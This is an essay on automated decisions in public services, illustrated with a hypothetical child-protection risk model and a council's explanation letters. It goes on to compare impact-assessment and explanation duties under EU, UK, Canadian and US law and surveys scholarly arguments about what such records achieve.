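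After a neighbour called, a care worker visited, interviewed the family and the neighbour, consulted the model and decided that the child should go into care. The parents blame both referrals on a neighbour who had fallen out with them, and say they never needed their earlier contact with the service.

The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant. Inputs that are zero for the Smiths, such as past domestic abuse, add nothing.

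| Fact | Weight | Smith family | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | +0.4088 |
| Income (£) | −0.0002 | 11,953 | −2.3906 |
| Dependent children | 0.0240 | 1 | +0.0240 |
| Age of first parent | −0.0004 | 41 | −0.0164 |
| Age of second parent | −0.0196 | 28 | −0.5488 |
| Past referrals | 1.0389 | 2 | +2.0778 |
| Past use of children's social care | 1.3304 | Yes | +1.3304 |
| First parent works part-time | 0.2169 | Yes | +0.2169 |
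| Second parent unemployed | 0.3675 | Yes | +0.3675 |
| Criminal record, either parent | 0.4105 | Yes | +0.4105 |
| Public benefits | 0.3582 | Yes | +0.3582 |
| **Total** | | | **+2.2383** |

The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the child will go into care. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of 2.2383 gives odds of about 9.38 to 1. The probability is therefore 9.38 ÷ (9.38 + 1), or 90.36%. This is above the threshold of 50%, which corresponds to a total of zero, so the model classifies the child as "at risk".

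Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation without the facts that the parents dispute.

| Facts removed | Total | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 90% |
| Conviction | 1.83 | 86% |
| One referral | 1.20 | 77% |
| Both referrals | 0.16 | 54% |
| Both referrals and conviction | −0.25 | 44% |
| Both referrals and past use of the service | −1.17 | 24% |

Together, the two referrals multiply the odds by about eight. The model counts referrals regardless of who made them, so two calls from one hostile neighbour have the same effect as separate warnings from a doctor and a teacher. It also treats a conviction from a demonstration like a conviction for assault. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, call this partial observability, meaning that a model treats different people alike because it lacks the information that distinguishes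 them.

The new figures show that the result depends on two referrals that somebody can investigate, but not that the child was safe at home. The parents may be wrong about who made the referrals, and a neighbour who dislikes a family can still be right about a child. A probability of 44% is also not low, although it is just below the threshold the council chose.

The same method is a poor way to advise people about their behaviour. The ICO suggests that people might learn what they could change to get a better outcome, but the Smiths can't change their ages, the conviction or other people's phone calls. It would be accurate but insulting to tell them that, with everything else the same, they would have been below the threshold if they had earned about £11,200 more a year.

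### A letter that reassures and a letter that explains

Suppose the council took the child into care on 10 March 2026 and the parents wrote to ask why. By then, according to the worked record, the council had decided to count only referrals that a social worker had confirmed. Suppose also that the Smiths' old file doesn't record the outcome of either referral, and that the council can't find the assessment the care worker should have written before seeing the score. Retraining would have changed the model's weights, but this example uses the workbook's figures.

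An officer who wanted only to reassure the parents might write this:

> Dear Mr and Mrs Smith,
>
> We understand that this is a very difficult time. Our carefully tested system helps us keep children safe. We assessed its ethical impact before introducing it, and we continue to monitor it. It is 86% accurate, and a trained professional makes every decision. We hope this reassures you that we considered your case fairly. You can find out more in our privacy notice.

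After reading this letter, the parents still don't know their score, what raised it or whom to call. Even if every factual statement in it is true, it gives them nothing they could check or dispute.

With the record and the case file side by side, the officer could write something more useful:

> Dear Mr and Mrs Smith, you asked why we took your child into care on 10 March, and what part our computer model played. The model gave a 90% chance that your child would go into care within six months, and we treat anything above 50% as high. The score predicts what the council will do. It does not measure danger to your child. Two past referrals raised the score most, and you told us that they came from a neighbour who had a dispute with you. Without them, the score would have been 54%. Without them and the conviction from a demonstration, it would have been 44%. We knew that unfounded referrals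 could raise a family's score, so before we started using the model, we decided to count only referrals that a social worker had confirmed. This did not solve the problem for older files, because many of them, including yours, do not show what the social worker found. We counted both referrals. In tests, about 14 of every 100 children the model flagged did not go into care. We cannot tell from those tests whether it was right about your child. Our staff must not use the score as a reason to remove a child, and they must write their own assessment before they see it. We cannot find that assessment in your file, so we cannot show you that we followed this rule. A senior social worker who had no part in the decision will now review it without seeing the score. They will meet you, look into the referrals and consider how your child is now, then send you their decision and reasons by 16 April.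 If they find that your child should come home, we will start arranging it that day. You can call the reviewer on the number above to send us evidence, ask questions or see the full record on the model. You can also complain or get legal advice at any time, without waiting for the review.

The paragraph on referrals draws on the record's September entry, including its note on residual harm. The warning about what the score predicts comes from the February entry. The officer found the rest in the case file. The officer repeats the parents' account of who made the referrals but does not confirm it, because people may stop reporting concerns about children if the council reveals their names. The reviewer can look into the calls without telling the parents who made them.

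A council's lawyers might object to admitting that an assessment is missing, and they would have a point if the officer had guessed at the reason. But the parents' lawyer would probably find the gap anyway, and each week of delay may keep the child in care for no good reason.

The letter's last two paragraphs follow the ICO's advice to explain how a review works, how long it takes, what the reviewer will consider and how they will present their decision. The letter departs from the ICO's suggestion that one of the people involved in a review should have implemented the original decision. The care worker can help the reviewer understand what happened, but the parents would have little reason to trust a review in which the care worker also had a say in the result.

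A council using the *Data Ethics Workbook* (2024), also from the Department for Education, records how staff who use a tool can dispute its output, and how the people affected can "ask questions or raise concerns". Asking questions or raising concerns is weaker than disputing the output, and the Smiths need to be able to dispute it as much as the care worker does.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that people need to test a decision as well as understand it. He proposes a right to change the inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without seeing inside the model. The figures of 54% and 44% provide a limited test of this kind, but the council chose which facts to remove. The Smiths also dispute their past contact with the service, so they might have wanted the 24% figure. The reviewer should run any changes the Smiths ask for.

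Stewart also studied 168 legal cases about automated decisions. In the finished cases, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without it. Stewart warns that selection probably explains much of the difference, since cases that reach court aren't typical. The coding may also widen the gap, because Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and those people probably had stronger cases already. The figures are a reason to give the Smiths something to test, but they are weak evidence that doing so would change the result.

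The record may also change after the letter goes out. In the worked example, the council decided on 19 May to stop counting voluntary support as past contact. If the Smiths' contact five years ago was voluntary, counting it was a second weakness that raised their score, and the April letter didn't mention it. The council should write to them again and tell the reviewer.

### Why a safer system does not prove a decision right

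Suppose the rule about confirmed referrals reduced false alarms from 14 to 8 of every 100 children flagged. The council could truthfully tell the Smiths that it had cut false alarms by more than 40%. But 8 of every 100 flagged children would still be flagged wrongly, and the Smiths could not tell from the lower rate whether their child was one of them.

A mitigation can also create new mistakes while reducing the total. The new rule might have removed ten false alarms from the hundred and brought in ten other children, four of them wrongly. The total number of false alarms would still fall from 14 to 8, but four families would be worse off because of the mitigation.

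The gap exists even when a prediction about a group is exactly right. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of an electricity company that knows 5% of a certain group of customers will leave with an unpaid debt. Alice has never missed a payment, but she has to pay a large deposit because she belongs to the group. The company was wrong to expect trouble from her, even though it made no statistical error.

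*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested three real automated systems that decided whether people who complained should get money. On average, the gaps between groups were less than half a percentage point, but writing the same complaint in two different styles changed the decision in 2.6 to 6.3% of cases. A test of group averages alone would have missed most of these changes.

Error rates still matter. If the council knew only the model's inputs about a family, a low rate of false alarms would be a good reason to take a flag seriously. The rate becomes a worse guide once somebody learns something specific about the case. The figure of 14 in 100 is an average for all flagged children, including those whose referrals nobody disputes. The rate could be much higher among families with old, unconfirmed referrals, but the council hasn't measured it for that group.

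A mitigation does more to explain a particular decision if it was applied in that case and addresses the point in dispute. The September rule would answer much of the Smiths' complaint if a social worker had confirmed both referrals, but it didn't help them because their file was too old. The rule on independent assessments is relevant too, but the council can't show that anyone followed it. Even a perfect result on a test for racial bias might have nothing to do with a quarrel between neighbours. An officer should check each mitigation against both conditions before mentioning it in a letter.

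The guidance differs slightly on how much an organisation must show. In The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, an adequate explanation demonstrates that both the specific decision and the process behind it were safe and fair. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, and asks it to give an assurance that the system operated reliably in that case. The Smiths' score would pass the ICO's test because the model calculated it correctly, even though two of the facts it used may have been misleading.

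Cen and Raghavan would make the council do more before acting. They argue that any rule learned from data will have exceptions, and that usually nobody can tell in advance who they are. When the possible harm is serious, they want decision-makers to presume that the person is an exception and to act only if they are confident that the person isn't. The person doesn't have to prove that the model made a mistake.

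This is harder to apply to the Smiths than to someone refused a loan, because a presumption in the parents' favour could leave a child in a dangerous home, which is also a serious harm. The council can still accept the more modest part of the argument, that it has to look for signs that the family is an exception before it relies on the score. A conviction from a demonstration and two referrals with no recorded outcome are both such signs.

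Software might help staff notice such cases. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) presents a prototype that shows people how well a system's inputs represent them. A poor fit could prompt staff to look more closely at the case before anyone uses the score. The reviewer would still have to investigate the referrals and meet the family to find out whether the Smiths' child was in danger.

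## What laws require of the record and of the explanation

A council that wrote the longer letter to the Smiths would do more than the law requires. Europe, the UK and North America all have rules that require some organisations to record the harms they foresee, and other rules that require some to explain decisions to people. The two kinds often cover different systems and rarely refer to each other. The details of each law that matter to a family are who must keep a record, when they must update it, who can see it, what the family learns about its own case, and whether it learns about mitigations.

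### The EU's data protection law

Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use people's data, to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing. The controller always needs one if it uses automated processing to evaluate people systematically and extensively, and uses the results to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The DPIA has to describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks, so it contains most of what an impact record needs.

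The controller must review the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) at least when the risk changes. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. It should ask for affected people's views "where appropriate", but it doesn't have to publish the DPIA or show it to them.

Articles 13 and 14 cover the notice an organisation gives when it obtains someone's data, and Article 15 covers requests that people make later. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts, along with their significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such a decision, people can usually give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human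 to intervene.

A lender could probably satisfy the phrase "expected consequences" without drawing on its impact record. It would have to explain that a low score may lead to a refusal, but not that its scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories, or what it had done about that.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what "logic involved" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because a credit company's automated check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The credit company might meet the standard by telling her how far different data would have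 changed the result, much as the council did when it recalculated the Smiths' score without the referrals. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

The ruling strengthens the outcome-based side of an explanation considerably. It gives nobody a right to know which mistakes the credit company had foreseen.

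The GDPR requires a DPIA even if a person makes the final decision with the help of a score, but the right to learn about the logic clearly applies only if software decides alone. The court narrowed this gap in 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), where it treated a credit score as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If staff really weigh the score against other evidence, the organisation must still keep a record but may not have to explain the logic.

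### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, partly closes that gap. It sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including those for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

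Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must record in the FRIA how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom the system may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also state what it will do if those risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

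That last item concerns harm that has already happened. Apart from human oversight, Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to list what it did to make harm less likely, although the company that supplied the system has its own risk-management duties. A FRIA with only the compulsory items would therefore be a poor basis for telling a family what the deployer had done to protect them. The Turing template would supply much more through its repeated questions about addressing each concern.

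A deployer must update the FRIA when it considers that one of the listed elements has changed. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents they need for their work through that authority. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. A family could look there, but neither Article 26 nor Article 86 requires anyone to tell them about the summary.

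Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk obligations because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 26 and 27 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

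If a system was already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the rules generally apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A council in an EU country that launched a listed system in January 2026 could therefore run it for more than four years before it had to complete a FRIA.

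The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Article 86 is outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A person who asked for an explanation now might well be told that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet.

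The Act's list also may not cover both models in the earlier examples. It includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, so a respite-care model would probably count. Removing a child isn't a benefit or service that a family applies for, so the list might not cover a model that predicts whether a child will enter care, even though removal is the more drastic decision.

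The official template for the FRIA is late too. The amended Article 27 still requires the EU's AI Office to develop one, with an automated tool to help deployers fill it in. The template was not ready after legislators adopted the changes at the end of June 2026, according to the software vendor Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*. It must let deployers copy in or refer to relevant parts of their DPIA. That should reduce duplicated work, but a deployer could carry over an assessment that concentrated on data and missed other harms.

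### The UK

British organisations must maintain their DPIAs as well as carry them out (Mondaq, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, 2026). The UK inherited Article 35 from the EU, so its rules on what a DPIA must contain and on reviewing it are much the same as the EU's. The regulator can demand to see a DPIA, but the organisation has no general duty to publish it. The parents could request the council's DPIA under the Freedom of Information Act, though the council could withhold parts of it. Central government departments must publish short records of some algorithmic tools, but the policy that requires this doesn't bind councils.

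The rules on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*. Until then, UK law prohibited significant decisions by software alone unless an exception applied. The UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) now permits most of them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records, and requires four safeguards instead. The organisation has to:

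- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention;
- let the person contest the decision.

These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. To judge this, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. If a social worker reads the file, weighs the score and is free to disagree with it, the safeguards would normally not apply.

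The council's rule that social workers write their own assessment before seeing the score makes the decision less automated, so a council that follows it owes the Smiths less explanation under the Act. Because that assessment is missing, the Smiths' lawyer could argue that the care worker simply followed the model and that all four safeguards applied. The visit and the interviews would count against this argument.

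The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), is part of the regulator's draft guidance on the new rules. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May and had not published the final version by mid-November. The first safeguard is fairly demanding, because the organisation must explain the actual decision, how it reached it and the effect on the person, rather than just repeat its privacy notice. It should also state which factors contributed, whether it used profiling, and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. A refused borrower, for instance, might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

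The respite-care council's monthly check of refusals would not meet the draft's standard for human intervention. Spot checks don't count, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. The reviewer needs access to the original facts and the authority to change the result. The organisation has to act on a challenge within a month, with up to two more months for complex or multiple requests.

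The draft's list of what people should be told does not include mitigations. The ICO does advise organisations to monitor how often reviewers overturn decisions, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. A team could reopen its impact record if the rate is high. But the draft would not require the organisation to tell someone contesting a decision that reviewers had reversed many similar ones.

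Ministers could change this without another Act. Article 22D, which the 2025 Act added to the UK GDPR, lets them require further safeguards through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. They could, for example, require an organisation to tell people which relevant harms it had identified and what it had done about them.

### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government imposes the duty on its own departments through an internal instruction rather than a general law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to technology that "assists or replaces" a human decision-maker, so a department can't avoid it by having an official make the final decision. It doesn't cover provinces or municipalities.

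A senior official must complete and publish an AIA before the system goes live. The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to check that the answers match the system it built. After that, it must review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that significant changes to a system call for a new AIA. Anyone can read the results on the government's open data portal.

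The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Points for the risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and points for the mitigation answers add up to a mitigation score of at most 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

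Suppose a federal department ran something like the respite-care model. The maximum points below are the tool's own, and the department's points are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Department's points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 24 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **92** |

The raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54%, which falls in Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, it has 79% of the maximum and the score stays the same. With 62 points it has just over 80%, so the tool multiplies the raw score by 0.85. This lowers the score to 78.2, or 46%, which falls in Level II.

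That single point matters because the level determines the department's duties to the public. The duties below come from the 2023 text of the directive, which the government has since amended.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice through every service channel | The same notice, plus a published account of how the system works, its training data and the results of reviews or audits | As Level III |
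| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | An individual one with every refusal of a benefit or service and every regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The head of the department | The Treasury Board |
| Recourse | Any available way to challenge the decision | As Level I | As Level I | As Level I |

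In the example, one more mitigation point would let the department remove the human decision-maker. The timing of the questionnaire could make this worse, because a department that starts at Level III might add safeguards because of that level, earn mitigation points for them in the second AIA and finish at Level II, where some of them are no longer compulsory.

The weighting has other weak points. The questions about effects on people carry at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact, and no points anywhere else, would score 31% and be rated Level II. The questions on consultation are worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still reach 87% and receive the deduction. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when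 they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but it makes a system look safer when the department doesn't know the answer to a risk question.

Still, Canadians who lose a benefit get a fuller explanation than the British rules would usually require. From Level II upwards, the explanation has to cover the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output and the main factors behind the decision, whether or not an official was involved. It does not have to cover the risks in the AIA or the measures against them. A recipient who knew about the AIA could look it up and try to work out which parts were relevant.

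In its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the government proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system, and use them to find and correct problems. It also proposed that ways of challenging a decision be timely, effective and easy to access. The proposal on complaints would add to the record what happens to people, which a questionnaire can't capture by itself.

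### The United States

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds most federal agencies. It defines high-impact AI, roughly, as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy such a system, update it periodically and monitor the system for harm. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, plans for reassessment, and an independent review. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices or stop using the systems that fell short, unless they obtained a waiver.

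The assessment is mainly for the agency and OMB, although agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Under the previous memorandum, M-24-10 of 2024, agencies also had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. M-25-21 omits that practice, so people may be able to appeal a decision without knowing that AI's role in it gives them a reason to.

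Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to linking the record to the explanation. It required many businesses that use high-risk systems to assess them every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken against them, and the state's attorney general could demand to see it. Businesses had to tell people who received an adverse decision the main reasons for it, how the system had contributed and what data it had used, and give them a chance to correct the data and appeal. They also had to publish a statement on their websites about how they managed the risk of discrimination.

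In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow more time to revise it. The 2024 text is therefore useful as a model for writing such a duty, but a business in Colorado needs to check what has replaced or amended it before relying on these details.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They cover businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties towards consumers. Before using the software, a business has to tell people what it is for, how it works and, unless an exception applies, how to opt out. Afterwards, people can ask about the logic and the outcome in their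 own case.

Separately, the business must assess the risks to consumers' privacy and describe its safeguards. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The regulator and the attorney general can request the full report, but consumers have no such right, even though the safeguards are meant to protect them.

The Colorado and California rules are aimed at businesses, and the federal memorandum is aimed at federal agencies. A county that used a model like the Smiths' could fall outside all three, though other state laws and constitutional rights to fair procedure would still apply.

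### Whether any law joins the two duties

None of these regimes requires an organisation to tell the recipient of an automated decision which harms it foresaw and how it reduced them. The 2020 UK guidance recommends this only as good practice. Where the law requires an explanation to the recipient, that explanation mostly concerns the outcome: the data, the factors, the result and how to challenge it.

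Most of these laws go no further than publication. Canada publishes the whole questionnaire, the EU will publish summaries of public authorities' FRIAs, and Colorado's 2024 text required a general statement on discrimination. In each case, the person affected has to find the document and connect it to a decision. That is hard for parents who have just lost a service or a child, whereas an officer with the record and the case file could do it in an afternoon.

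The GDPR already contains a combined duty for data breaches. If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell them, in plain language, about the likely consequences and the measures it has taken or proposes, including measures to mitigate the harm. An EU hospital that loses a patient's file may therefore have to explain its mitigations to the patient, but it has no equivalent duty if it uses software that wrongly gives the patient a low priority for treatment.

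After a breach, everyone on the list has lost control of their data, whereas a foreseen error in a model may have affected only a few of the people it scored, and nobody may know which ones. A duty to list every foreseen harm in every letter would give people many irrelevant warnings. A narrower duty could cover only the entries that bear on the decision or on a point the person disputes, as the council's letter to the Smiths did.

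| Regime | Who keeps a record | When they update it | Who sees it | What the recipient learns | Must this include mitigations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers, before high-risk processing | At least when the risk changes | The data protection authority, on request or if a high risk remains | Logic, significance and expected consequences, if software decides alone | No |
| EU AI Act (Articles 26 and 27 from December 2027 for listed uses) | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | When a listed element changes | The market surveillance authority; rights bodies through it; the public, in summary, for public authorities | That a high-risk system is in use; on request, its role and the main elements of the decision | No |
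| UK | Controllers, before high-risk processing | At least when the risk changes | The regulator; requesters under freedom of information law, in part | Factors, reasons, effect and ways to challenge, if software decides alone (draft guidance) | No |
| Canada | Federal departments | On a schedule, and when function or scope changes | Everyone | A published general explanation at Level I; individual reasons for refusals from Level II | No, but the AIA is public |
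| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Periodically | The agency and OMB | Human review and appeal where appropriate; no general duty to notify | No |
| Colorado (2024 text) | Many businesses using high-risk systems | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | The attorney general, on request | Main reasons, the system's contribution and the data used; correction and appeal | No, but a public statement covers discrimination |
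| California | Businesses whose processing poses significant privacy risks | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | The privacy regulator and attorney general, on request | Notice before use; on request, the logic and outcome | No |

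## Arguments about what such a record can achieve

No law obliges a council to explain its mitigations to a family like the Smiths, so a council that does must think the record behind the letter is worth the staff time. Scholars disagree about whether such records are worthwhile, and much of their disagreement is about who has to read a record for it to do any good. Most of them write about AIAs or DPIAs rather than the 2020 guidance, but their arguments apply to any impact record.

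### Changing a design while change is cheap

Leslie and colleagues put some of their hardest questions, including whether to build a model at all, at the start of a project. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst gives the usual reason for this order in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He writes that one aim of an assessment is to make builders think methodically about a system's effects before putting it into use, so they can deal with risks before they become too costly to correct. Advocates of "values in design" have argued for decades that the earlier a team considers social values, the more likely the finished product is to reflect them.

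Selbst's example of hiring software shows which choices are easy to change early. An employer could train the model to predict sales figures, length of stay or performance review scores. Any of these targets is defensible, but they favour different groups of applicants. Before training, switching targets might take a meeting and a new data request. Two years later, the employer may have built its whole recruitment process around the model's scores.

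Early reflection works only if the team can foresee a harm at that stage and is willing to change the design because of it. Often the team cannot foresee the harm, because the design is easiest to change when the team knows least about what will go wrong. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared impact assessments in five fields, including environmental protection and human rights, and observed that different impacts become apparent at different times. They describe the harms of algorithmic systems as often scattered across many people and hard to anticipate. Some arise when a system meets social conditions that nobody planned for, and others when several separately managed systems affect the same person. In the fictional children's record, the parents who stopped asking for support suffered a harm of this sort.

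Repeating the SIA's questions partly addresses this objection. A team can also foresee some harms from the design alone. For example, it can see before launch that a model trained on past care decisions will learn to predict care decisions. Early reflection can also make later changes easier, for instance if the council decides to keep its experienced screeners for the first year. The argument for early reflection is therefore convincing for choices about purpose, target and data, but much less so for how families and staff will react.

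If early reflection changes designs, dated records should show changes such as a replaced target, a dropped input or an abandoned project, with an earlier entry giving the reason. Teams that answer the questions at the start should make more of these changes than similar teams that answer them just before launch. The teams need to be similar because careful people may both reflect more and design better. Records in which the only mitigations are staff training, notices and further monitoring would count against the argument, since a team can add all of those to a finished system.

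### Connecting the assessment to the explanation

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri make the argument closest to the 2020 guidance in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (2021). They observe that the GDPR governs automated decisions in two ways. It gives people individual rights, which mostly help them understand a system that has made a decision about them. It also tries to bring expertise and oversight to the system as a whole, partly by having regulators and companies work together. The DPIA belongs to the second approach, but Kaminski and Malgieri argue that it links the two, because it can both improve the system and safeguard the individual's rights.

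Malgieri and Kaminski want organisations to use the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to produce "multi-layered explanations". An earlier conference version of their paper, *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR* (2020), lists the layers as general information about the algorithm, group-based explanations and the legal justification of individual decisions.

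In the general layer, the council would tell every family that the children's model predicts entry into care, what data the model uses, and that staff must not remove a child because of a score. The council could take all of this from its entries on purposes and mitigations.

The group layer would explain how the model treats families with something in common, such as old referrals with no recorded outcome. The council hasn't measured the false alarm rate for that group, and its assessment would be the natural place to record it.

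The individual layer has to justify the council's decision to the family. The model's weights show how it arrived at 90% for the Smiths' child, but they don't establish that the council was entitled to take the child into care. The council needs legally acceptable reasons for doing so, and it has to explain why they apply to this family. An accurate account of the calculation might even show that the council had no such reasons.

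Most of the legal debate has been about whether the GDPR contains an individual right to explanation. Kaminski and Malgieri find this focus too narrow because it leaves out the tools that the GDPR applies to whole systems and how these could support individual rights. In practice, a right to an explanation can't supply facts that nobody has collected. If nobody at the council ever compared false alarms across groups, the Smiths can't obtain the comparison by asking for it. Malgieri and Kaminski also describe explanation as circular, which presumably means that an organisation should use what it learns from individual cases to update its assessment.

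Organisations write DPIAs for readers other than the people affected. Edwards and Veale (2018) point out in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that these assessments help builders and regulators, and users only indirectly. Candour may be a bigger problem than readability. A team that expects a family's lawyer to read its record has a reason to write fewer or vaguer entries. According to the February entry in the children's record, the model may give low scores to children in danger, and a cautious council lawyer would probably want to delete that sentence. Selbst similarly worries that demanding complete openness could make companies less willing to cooperate with a regulator.

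Kaminski and Malgieri could reply that they are proposing a new way to use the DPIA, not describing current practice. They ask organisations to write it with explanations in mind, and they call for a model assessment for this purpose. A team that knows from the start which parts will go to families can write those parts for them. This improves readability more than candour, which would require someone outside the team to be able to compare the published layers with the full record.

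Mike (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about the same part of the GDPR. Mike argues that people need explainable AI to contest automated decisions, but that it isn't enough without safeguards such as genuine human oversight, rights to challenge and DPIAs.

The letters that people receive are the best place to check whether an organisation's assessments inform its explanations. Organisations with detailed assessments should be able to include facts that others can't, such as the error rate for people in the recipient's position or a mitigation that failed, and an outsider should be able to trace each fact to a dated entry. Complaints should lead to new entries. If organisations with excellent assessments send the same stock paragraphs as everyone else, their assessments are not informing their explanations.

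### Information without a remedy

Edwards and Veale doubt that individual explanations can achieve much of what people expect of them. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", which they describe as "an illusion of remedy rather than anything substantively helpful", and compare it to online consent. Privacy policies were supposed to give people control over their data, but hardly anyone reads them and nobody can negotiate them, so clicking "agree" has become a formality that mainly protects the company.

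Edwards and Veale's first reason is the burden on the individual. Even an ordinary request for one's own data takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use such requests effectively. Someone who wants to challenge an algorithm has to make the request and then mount a case, often without legal aid, and the regulator who might help is short of staff and technical knowledge. They add that the GDPR's restriction to fully automated decisions is likely to exclude the areas where people most need transparency, such as child protection.

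An explanation may also fail to reveal what is wrong with a system. Most bias is unintentional, and researchers struggle to find it even when they have the whole data set. Sometimes it appears only when somebody compares everyone the system has dealt with. Edwards and Veale give the example of political adverts that campaigns targeted at individual British voters. Outsiders could not know which adverts each voter had received. Volunteers installed a tool to record the ones they saw, but this produced only a partial and unrepresentative count.

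The last problem is that an explanation usually comes after the harm. Edwards and Veale would therefore give more attention to tools that don't depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments, certification, organisations that bring cases on behalf of users, and secure repositories where outsiders could examine models and data. They acknowledge that these tools have weaknesses. For example, certifiers are paid by the companies they certify, which gives them a reason not to punish those companies. Selbst expects a similar problem with private firms that sell impact assessments.

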